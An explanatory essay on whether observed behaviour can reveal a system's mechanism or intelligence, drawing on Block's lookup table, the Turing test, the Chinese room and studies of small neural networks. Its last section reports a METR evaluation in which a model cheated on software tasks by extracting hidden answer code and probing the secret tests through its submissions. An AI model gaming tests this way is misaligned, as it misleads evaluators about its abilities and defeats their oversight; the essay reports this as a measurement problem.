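People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because observation alone cannot supply them. For example, we might assume that Ann's decisions in the morning reflect her goals better than those she makes when tired.

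Many methods for inferring goals already make an assumption about the planner, commonly that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose better actions more often but make random mistakes. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If Ann gives in every evening, researchers who rely on it will conclude that she wants the ice cream. Other researchers have built particular biases into the planner, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and then inferred a person's biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions will let them infer the rest from data, but they do not claim to have found such a set.

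Assumptions about a system's construction can also help identify its mechanism. Assuming that the odd-even machine had at most two states was enough to identify its structure, and assuming a fixed time for each step would distinguish many of the models that Anderson showed could mimic one another. The experimenter needs some reason beyond the test results to believe these assumptions.

Behaviour alone therefore cannot single out one mechanism, but it can rule some out. A single wrong report would rule out both odd-even machines and every machine equivalent to them. Anderson made the same point about psychological models, and thought that finding one that fitted all the known results on imagery would be a considerable achievement, even if others fitted equally well.

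Mechanisms that produce the same behaviour can still have something in common. Any machine that always reports correctly whether it has received an odd or even number of ones must be in different states in the two cases, or it could not give different reports. Some theorems use a similar idea to recover an agent's model of its surroundings from its policy, given assumptions about how well it performs. Such reasoning cannot reveal the four-state machine's extra information, because a machine without it can behave in exactly the same way.

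## Does the mechanism matter to whether a system is intelligent?

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains why philosophers disagree about intelligent machines by contrasting having a cold with being fluent in Italian. A child can fake a cold by producing the symptoms without the hidden cause. Nobody can fake fluency through an hour of Italian conversation, because talking like that is what being fluent means. A machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent if intelligence is like a cold, but not if it is like fluency. In the second case, it would not matter that behaviour leaves the mechanism uncertain.

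### Judging by performance

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Shieber quotes Turing's prediction that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Turing thought that success would be enough to show thinking, but not necessary. A machine might think in its own way and imitate a person poorly, just as slow arithmetic would give away a person pretending to be a machine.

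Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They use a common definition of it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports this definition along with philosophers' reactions. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and his colleagues believe that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that demanding the third would exclude most people from counting as generally intelligent.

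Chen and his colleagues see no reason to require more evidence of intelligence from a machine than from a person. When we judge other people's intelligence, they write, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". We rely on what people say and which problems they solve.

They respond similarly to the charge that language models have no world model. In their view, a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A system that can say what would happen if someone dropped a glass instead of a cushion meets this requirement, at least for falling objects, however it arrives at the answer.

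A related charge is that the models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. As Johnson presents it, the charge implies that the models must fail on truly new problems. That is a prediction about behaviour, so success on new problems would count against it. No test result could refute the separate claim that a system could solve every new problem and still understand nothing.

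Chen and his colleagues also deny that factual errors or slow learning rule out general intelligence. People have false memories too, and a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a single year. Chollet's measure of intelligence, which rewards efficient learning, would rate those two players differently.

Several philosophers replied in comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition refers to the tasks humans can do, some of which involve controlling a body, yet the four researchers call requiring a body an anthropocentric bias. Will Conner thought the researchers had too quickly dismissed the idea that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. They replied that an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. These objections concern which abilities the definition should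 include. It could exclude physical tasks, for example, and most of the argument would still hold.

Tim Maudlin goes further and denies that we judge other people by their behaviour alone, because we also know that their answers come from a human brain. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but would need to look more closely after learning that the shop also sold convincing imitations. Maudlin argues that knowing how engineers built a language model should affect our judgement in the same way. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it does not show that the models lack intelligence. Bergen himself says that he and his colleagues do not understand why such systems work so well.

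So far, both sides could agree that behaviour is evidence of intelligence and disagree only about how strong that evidence is. Maudlin also makes a claim about what intelligence is. He says that a large enough table of answers could do any task involving typed questions and replies, but that nobody would call the table intelligent.

### Block's table

Block gives the best-known version of this argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. He fixes problems in the behavioural view before arguing against it.

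Block's first repair removes the judge, because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that we can define a "sensible" reply without relying on a judge's opinion, though he doubts that anyone can.

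He also changes the criterion from passing a test to having a capacity, because a machine might pass once by luck, and an intelligent being might fail because it is paralysed or prefers to look stupid. On the revised view, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody actually makes.

Block's argument against this view has three premises:

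1. If the view is correct, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks is intelligent.
2. A machine that looked up every reply in a table could have that capacity.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.

It follows that the view is wrong, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Block calls this conclusion *psychologism*.

To build the machine, a team of programmers writes one sensible reply to each opening remark a judge could type, then one to each remark that could follow, and so on, for conversations of up to an hour. For consistency, they might always write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. If the judge had only 10 remarks to choose from at each turn, a three-turn conversation would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies. A real judge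 has far more choice, but the number of conversations that someone can type in an hour is still finite.

Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". Shieber traces the idea of such a machine back to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who in 1956 imagined one with "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli". They saw that it would satisfy Turing's definition without matching our ordinary idea of thinking.

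Block answers the worry that the one-hour limit is a cheat by saying that the programmers could prepare for a test of any fixed length, and that people have limits too, since no human could pass a test lasting 500 years. A critic could say that people could continue indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got tired or died. But that description separates a person's language abilities from their memory and motivation, so it already refers to internal processes.

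Psychologism does not require intelligent beings to think as we do. Block imagines Martians who behave like humans but process information differently. Humans might reason about an English sentence directly in English, for example, while Martians first translate it into a logical notation. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent. His conclusion rules out at least one kind of mechanism but allows many others.

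### Whose intelligence is it?

The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Block supports it partly by saying that the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because a sensible person is at the other end. He also describes Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance in Jones's games belongs to the grandmasters.

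One objection is that, by this reasoning, every program's intelligence would belong to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could produce answers its makers never considered. Its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even though the parents helped produce it.

The argument does not depend on the programmers. In a footnote, Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if the table had come into existence by a cosmic accident. In his view, it lacks sufficiently rich information processing. He admits he cannot say exactly what this richness is, but he does not think he has to, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition.

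That defence works only if the table is as clear a case as the paper clip. Most people seem to share Block's intuition, but anyone who agrees with Legg and Hutter that only performance counts can reject the third premise.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, attacks the table-lookup argument in another way, by asking where the table came from. Suppose an actor secretly types Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, which is plainly cheating. Then suppose a crowd of actors records a reply to every possible next message just before the judge types one. The judge is still talking to actors, with a slight delay. The actors could work two messages ahead, then three, until they had recorded the whole table. McDermott sees no point at which the cheating stops, so he disqualifies any table that people wrote in this way.

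McDermott then describes a table with a different origin. Suppose scientists have written a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. Programmers often use software that rewrites a program to make it faster without changing what it does. For example, if a program repeats a step three times, the software can write the step out three times and remove the instruction to repeat it. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, a long series of such changes could turn the model of Aunt Bertha into a table. McDermott finds no plausible point in the series at which the program would stop being intelligent, and concludes that we cannot simply assume the table is unintelligent.

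This weakens Block's third premise, but it does not show that the table is intelligent, because small changes can add up to a large one even if no single step makes the difference. McDermott's two arguments are also in tension. To fill the table with finished replies, the rewriting software has to work out how the model would reply in every possible conversation. If the model thinks when it runs, most of that thinking would seem to happen while the software builds the table. The table would then be a recording of the model's thoughts, much like the recording made by actors that McDermott disqualifies.

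### How large the table would be

A message of 100 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, can take 27¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹⁴³. According to one estimate that Shieber discusses, based on current physics, the part of the universe that can affect us could store at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. A table with a separate reply to each possible message would not fit, even if each reply took only one bit.

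But most of those messages are gibberish, and one stored reply such as "Sorry?" could handle nearly all of them. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, which would give about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, plausible messages of 100 characters. Block cites a similar estimate by the psychologist George Miller of around 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences.

This smaller number does not save the table for long, because the right reply depends on everything the judge has typed so far.

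| Messages from the judge, 100 characters each | Possible conversations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10³⁰ |
| 2 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 3 | 10⁹⁰ |
| 4 | 10¹²⁰ |
| 5 | 10¹⁵⁰ |

By the fifth message, the table needs more replies than the universe has bits, and an hour-long conversation requires far more. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, assuming 100 sentences with only 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each. McDermott allows messages of up to 500 characters and estimates that the judge has about 10³⁶⁷ choices at each turn. Fifty turns would then require a table with well over 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries.

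### What a short conversation can exclude

A machine could pass one conversation without a complete table, using only replies to the remarks the judge happens to make. Those replies would fit on a sheet of paper. Shieber therefore has to show that success in a few conversations is good evidence about how the machine would do in others.

He borrows an idea from computer science, the *interactive proof*, in which someone tests a claim by asking unpredictable questions. Each correct answer could be luck, but the chance of a long run of lucky answers soon becomes tiny. Suppose we count a machine as having a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. We choose *k* of these at random, and it replies sensibly in more than 75% of them. If it really lacked the capacity, the probability of such a good result would be less than

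e^(−*k*/16)

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

A machine that relied on stored replies would need an enormous memory to do well in a conversation with a judge. If the judge types 800 characters, there are about 2⁸⁰⁰, or 10²⁴¹, plausible conversations. A table with 10¹²⁰ replies would cover only about one in 10¹²¹ of them, so the machine would almost certainly fail in a randomly chosen conversation.

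Shieber calculates how long a conversation must be to rule out a complete table. He generously assumes the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. At one bit per character, about 670 characters are enough, which takes less than a minute to say aloud. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, about 4,000 characters would be enough, which takes less than five minutes to say.

The same reasoning applies to language models. Johnson reports that judges in a 2025 Turing test judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each would hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If it can reply sensibly to most of the 10³⁰ plausible opening messages, it cannot be storing a separate reply to each.

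The test works only if the machine's makers cannot predict the questions. If a judge keeps to topics the programmers have prepared for, the transcript will be impressive but prove very little. Shieber points out that readers of the transcript cannot tell whether this happened, and can be sure only by asking the questions themselves. Real judges also do not choose at random from all possible conversations. Many begin with a greeting, and a small lookup table could answer many different greetings.

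Ruling out a complete table also leaves many other mechanisms possible. McDermott gives the example of a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. A complete table needs separate entries for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program can instead store whichever name it receives and use it later, so one rule replaces a huge number of entries. A machine that passes with a small memory must use some kind of shortcut. Block suggests that a limited table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who also get bored and misread questions. McDermott doubts that a modest collection of tricks would be enough, but calculating the table's size does not show which of them is right.

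### Why an impossible machine might still matter

Block accepts that the table may be physically impossible, but he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and he thinks one coherent counterexample is enough to refute it. Similarly, a married hermit would be a counterexample to the definition of "bachelor" as "man who lives alone", even if no such person had ever lived.

Block also suggests that the machine might be possible in a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and a small space can hold unlimited information. Shieber replies that the physical limit on storage does not depend on how finely matter can be divided. His reply makes the machine less realistic but does not affect Block's main point, and Shieber agrees that the machine is conceivable.

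Whether Block's impossible table undermines the Turing test depends on what someone claims the test shows. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing was not defining thinking, but claiming only that a machine that did well in his game would in fact be thinking. On this reading, his claim covers only machines that can exist, so Block's table is not a counterexample, although a real machine that passed without thinking would be.

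Daniel Dennett suggested another way to defend the definition after hearing an early version of Block's paper. He proposed adding that an intelligent system must avoid an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources it needs. The table fails this condition because each extra remark multiplies its size. Block replies that anyone who accepts the new definition concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how a system produces its replies.

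He also finds the condition hard to state. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to pass the test, some version of the table might qualify. Requiring a system to avoid the explosion altogether might exclude human brains, since they may also rely on methods that would become unmanageable in longer tasks. Shieber defends a version of the condition that limits storage, which he says simply excludes memorised answers. That seems a reasonable requirement for intelligence, but it concerns mechanism. Shieber shows that behaviour, together with a limit on memory, can provide evidence that a system meets it.

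Block doubts that any such condition would exclude every unintelligent machine. He imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so its memory need not grow as the conversation gets longer. Block suggests that this computer would only be simulating thought, and says the same of one that simulated your brain or your psychology. These cases are much less clear than the table, because the simulation has an internal state for each of yours. Shieber reports that Block later said he had gone too far here.

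In his comment on Daily Nous, Maudlin calls the size of the table "beside the point", because the example establishes that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour. He adds that language models prove such a system need not be larger than the universe. But this addition assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and his colleagues deny. The table example cannot settle that dispute, because language models do not look up complete conversations.

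Block's table is also a problem for Chen and his colleagues' definition of a world model. The table could answer questions about dropped glasses as well as a person could, so it would have a world model in their sense. They could accept this and say that "world model" refers only to an ability. But their answer would then no longer address critics who use the term for an internal representation and want to know whether language models contain one.

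### The Chinese room

Philosophers often discuss Block's table alongside the Chinese room, a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself in a room with English instructions for responding to Chinese characters. People pass questions in Chinese under the door, and by following the instructions he passes back answers that seem to come from a fluent speaker, although he doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the instructions as a program would only be following them too, so he concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

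Searle's argument is about understanding, and it applies to all programs. Block objects only to certain mechanisms. He thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and he published a reply to Searle. McDermott accuses Searle of treating one part of a computer as if it were a person, and then assuming that the whole system can understand only what that person would. Even if Searle is right, his argument does not help us rank programs, because it implies that a program that works out its answers and one that looks them up both lack understanding.

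## Neural networks that give the same answers in different ways

Block's table and Searle's room are thought experiments, but researchers have found trained neural networks that give the same answers using different internal processes. The clearest examples are very small networks, where researchers can check every answer and examine every unit.

### Addition on a circle

A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. This is addition *modulo* 12, in which we divide the ordinary sum by 12 and keep the remainder. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Each network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and scores each of the 59 possible answers. The highest-scoring answer is its output.

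Many of these networks represent numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways of adding with such a circle. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found the first, the *Clock* algorithm, in a similar network. On a 12-hour clock, it would add 10 and 3 as follows:

1. Place both numbers on the circle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90.
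2. Add the angles, which gives 390 degrees, or one full turn and 30 degrees.
3. Read off the number at 30 degrees, which is 1.

The network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. It can add angles by multiplying coordinates, using rules such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. The attention component of a transformer makes this multiplication possible.

The *Pizza* algorithm starts with the same circle but doesn't need to multiply one input by the other:

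1. Place both numbers on the circle, as before.
2. Find the point halfway between them. For 10 and 3, this point is inside the circle, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, in the direction of 15 degrees.
3. Double that direction to get 30 degrees, and read off 1.

The midpoints for any one answer lie on a line through the centre, so each answer has a pair of opposite regions shaped like pizza slices. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Ordinary layers compute absolute values easily.

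If *w* is the angle between a number and the next one up, the two algorithms give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer. The Pizza score's extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 4 are directly opposite each other, and so are 11 and 5. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although 10 + 4 gives 2 and 11 + 5 gives 4. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but the most nearly opposite pairs have midpoints less than 3% of the way from the centre to the edge.

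The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and with all six it was 100%. A Clock network needed only three circles to get everything right.

Someone who saw only the final answers could not tell the two complete networks apart. The scores distinguish them, because a Pizza network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. With one circle left in place, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Like the stopwatch times for the adding programs, the scores are a fuller record of behaviour than the answers alone.

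Zhong and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a network learned by varying how far its attention component could respond to the input, from not at all to the normal amount. Networks with little attention usually learned Pizza and those with more learned Clock, with a sharp change in between. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend this kind of controlled comparison to researchers who use AI models to explain human thought. In their view, a single model that behaves like a person shows at most that its mechanism is a possible one.

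Some networks use neither Clock nor Pizza. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy represented numbers on circles. Others arranged them along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study.

### Two algorithms or one?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. They say it resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about combining remainders.

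Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 meets both. The theorem guarantees a single solution because the range contains 7 × 13 = 91 numbers, and 7 and 13 have no common divisor greater than 1.

We cannot split 59 in this way, because it is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use approximate clues instead. Each circle puts the numbers in a different order, and a unit responds when the answer is in a particular stretch of its circle. Many numbers fit any one clue, but only the right answer fits all the clues well. Their theory predicts that the number of different circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the results of their experiments with Clock, Pizza and simpler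 networks are consistent with this.

The claim concerns an abstract algorithm, which McCracken and colleagues compare to a standard procedure for searching a network of connections. Programmers can write that procedure using different data structures. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may also carry out their shared algorithm very differently.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In the first layer after attention, both networks arranged the pairs of numbers on a flat disc, as the averaging step in Pizza would. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each network. The researchers conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

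Their measurements suggest that the two kinds of network are nearly the same, but not identical. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two kinds showed a small but statistically significant difference in which inputs their units responded to most strongly. They differed much more on the 2023 study's measure of whether small changes to the two inputs affect the scores in the same way. A simpler kind of network, which receives the two numbers side by side, formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disc as a flattened version of the doughnut, so they place both in one family.

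A formula that fits a network's scores may not describe the algorithm the network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, on artificial examples, the components of the Clock formula explain 81% of the variation in a pure Pizza pattern, and vice versa, so a fit of 81% is no evidence for either. The paper's own networks, which add modulo 31, showed almost no trace of the Pizza pattern. We would expect this from a Clock, but it would also fit the doughnut, since neither makes the scores depend much on the gap between the two numbers.

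Part of this disagreement is about how detailed a description of an algorithm should be. McCracken and colleagues use a coarse description, in which all these networks combine several approximate clues, but at a finer level the networks have differently shaped representations and different patterns of scores. The later work casts doubt on the idea that Clock and Pizza are two unrelated algorithms, but it does not overturn the finding that networks with perfect accuracy can have measurably different internals.

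### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network that adds modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can test it on all of them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) chose a task where they could see a network's complete behaviour at a glance. Each of their networks receives the position of a pixel and its distance from the centre of the image, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its answers for all the inputs considered.

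They compared two networks that draw seemingly identical skulls. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more that interested them as parents. The software then made small random changes to the parents' networks, sometimes adding new units, to produce the next generation. The skull's ancestors first became symmetrical, then resembled a face, and only later looked like a skull.

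To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same arrangement of units random weights and used *gradient descent*, the usual method for training neural networks, to train it to reproduce the colour of each pixel.

Every unit also has a value at every pixel, so each unit's values form a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some units correspond to recognisable features such as the eyes or mouth. The pictures in the trained network are a disorderly patchwork, and their left and right sides do not match until the final layer.

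Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. The researchers call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it describes the same thing in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because changing one feature disturbs others. They call the opposite a *unified factored* representation, and the evolved network comes close to having one.

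Both networks would get full marks if scored on the picture. Their internal differences matter to someone who wants to modify them, as they did to the engineer with the two odd-even machines. With the evolved network, an artist could widen the skull's mouth by changing a single weight.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network was orderly in combinations of units rather than in single ones. They analysed the main patterns across units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways. They chose the examples of weight changes they show, trying to present both networks at their best, and published all the others.

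A more serious limitation is that the two networks had different histories. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains that Picbreeder favours networks in which small changes produce variations that people find appealing. Visitors chose among the results of such changes in each generation, so it is not surprising that changing a weight in the evolved network gives an attractive result. Training rewarded the second network only for producing the right colours, not for using one description for both halves of the face.

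The comparison therefore shows that networks can behave identically but respond differently to change. It doesn't show that gradient descent always produces disorder, nor do Kumar and colleagues claim this. They cite an earlier experiment in which an evolutionary method similar to Picbreeder's worked towards a fixed target picture without human guidance. It produced more bloated networks than Picbreeder had for the same pictures, so having a single fixed goal may matter more than the training method. They also suggest that a network trained on very many skulls might learn symmetry without help, but leave that experiment to others.

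### Are large models fractured too?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have similar faults. One of their examples is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. When they asked how many objects a person with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers had, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They call this "clear evidence" of fracture, because a single procedure for adding should give the same total whatever the objects are.

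That conclusion is too strong to draw from six answers. The errors do show that something in GPT-3 depended on the objects, but a single adding procedure could also have produced 10 if an earlier step had given it a wrong number for one of the birds.

GPT-4, its successor, answers both questions correctly. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have acquired one general procedure, or may still have several separate ones that now all work. In the second case, the fracture would remain, but better scores would make it harder to detect.

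Studies of internal activity are more informative. Researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it kept track of the board. Further work found that it did so with many narrow rules, including one that applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and two particular squares beside it were occupied. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study of a Claude model adding 36 and 59, which found that the model worked partly by estimating that a number near 40 plus one near 50 is about 92.

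Other evidence points towards unified representations. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, which used the same compact mechanism for ordinary addition, for finding the month six months after August, and for finding the day five days after Wednesday. This is close to what Kumar and colleagues would call a unified representation, at least for adding. *A Polyphonic Conception* also notes that what researchers call "the" feature for a medical condition such as pre-eclampsia is often a group of internal representations with slightly different contents and much the same role.

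A large model may well have one mechanism for some concepts and several for others. The skull example shows why a high score cannot establish which is true of a given concept. It does not help us estimate how common each case is, because it involves a tiny network trained on one picture.

### Nearly the same outputs, different representations

The skull networks give the same colour for each pixel. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so two models can give probabilities that are close but not identical. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have almost the same probabilities and still have dissimilar representations, at least when closeness between the probabilities is measured in one common way.

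The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If two models give answer *y* the probabilities *p*(*y*) and *p*′(*y*) for the same input, the divergence for that input is

Σ *p*(*y*) × log(*p*(*y*) ÷ *p*′(*y*))

where the sum covers all possible answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. Each term contains *p*(*y*), so disagreements about answers that the first model considers very unlikely usually count for little.

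The proof concerns models that turn an input *x* into a list of numbers, f(*x*), and have another list, g(*y*), for each possible answer. The probability of an answer is

*p*(*y*) = exp(f(*x*) · g(*y*)) ÷ *Z*

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Language models typically choose tokens in this way, and f(*x*) is then the representation in the last layer.

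In outline, the proof starts with two models that have the same top answer for every input but different representations. It then increases a number, ρ, that controls how confident the models are. As ρ grows, both models give the shared top answer a probability close to 1 and the divergence shrinks towards zero, but the representations stay different.

A small example works in the same way. Suppose two models label pictures as cat, dog, lorry or ship, and each represents the four kinds of picture as points on a circle, a quarter-turn apart. The first model arranges them in the order cat, dog, lorry, ship, so cats are opposite lorries. The second uses the order cat, lorry, dog, ship, so cats are opposite dogs. In both models, the list for each label points in the same direction as its pictures and has length ρ. The table shows what happens when both models are given a picture of a cat.

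| ρ | Probability of "cat" in both models | Divergence | Disagreement about the odds of "dog" against "lorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.124 | a factor of about 7 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 | a factor of about 22,000 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.0005 | a factor of about 485 million |

By the last row, an observer would have to show the models very many pictures before noticing any difference in their labels. Yet the models arrange the four kinds of picture differently, and no rotation or stretching can turn one arrangement into the other, because these operations keep opposite points opposite.

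The last column shows that "dog" is a much more likely mistake than "lorry" for the first model and a much less likely one for the second. Both mistakes are so rare that this difference hardly affects the divergence, even though the difference grows as ρ increases.

It also indicates when similar representations do follow. For models of this form, the logarithm of the odds between any two answers is

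log(*p*(*y*₁) ÷ *p*(*y*₂)) = f(*x*) · (g(*y*₁) − g(*y*₂))

If two models agree exactly on these odds for every input and every pair of answers, they also agree on these products. If the differences between the answer lists also point in enough directions to fill the space, the products determine f(*x*) apart from a fixed linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. When the logarithms of the odds agree only approximately, the representations also match approximately, but small errors can become large if the answer lists differ very little in some direction. Two models therefore need to agree closely even on the odds of answers they almost never give.

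This condition is hard for an observer to verify from only the words a chat assistant chooses, because some of the relevant words may never appear. The condition also concerns only the last layer, and two models could reach matching representations there through different computations in earlier layers. The proof shows that close outputs do not guarantee similar representations. It does not show how often trained models differ in this way, and there is separate evidence that their representations sometimes converge.

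### Right answers by unintended routes

Test writers usually have a particular ability in mind, but a system may get the right answers without it. ConceptARC is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, but the largest shape is red in every grid. A solver that keeps the red shape will also get full marks.

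*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) addresses this problem by grading the rule as well as the grid. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the finished grid and the rule in words. They marked the grid as right or wrong, then judged by hand whether the rule captured the idea behind the puzzle. They applied the same criteria to people's answers. In our example, a model that gave the rule "keep the red shape" would get the grid right, but its rule would not count as the intended one.

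The value of this second grade depends on how well the stated rule reflects the process that produced the grid. The researchers consider the rules good evidence because they almost always matched the models' grids, even when the grids were wrong. That rules out careless explanations, but "keep the largest shape" can also match a grid that a model produced by looking for red. Shah and colleagues point out that models' explanations can misrepresent what determined their answers. The comparison with people is also incomplete. People's rules were available only for puzzles they had solved correctly, so the comparison leaves out the ideas behind their mistakes.

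Solving tasks in an unintended way can also change a score greatly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a set of software tasks. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

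METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

All three figures come from the same test of the same model, but the highest is at least 23 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting them as successes rewards the model for bypassing the task. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, although it seems fairer. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

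METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The figure of more than 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and all three depend on how well it detected cheating. The cheating rate may also depend on the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the harness, not just on the model.

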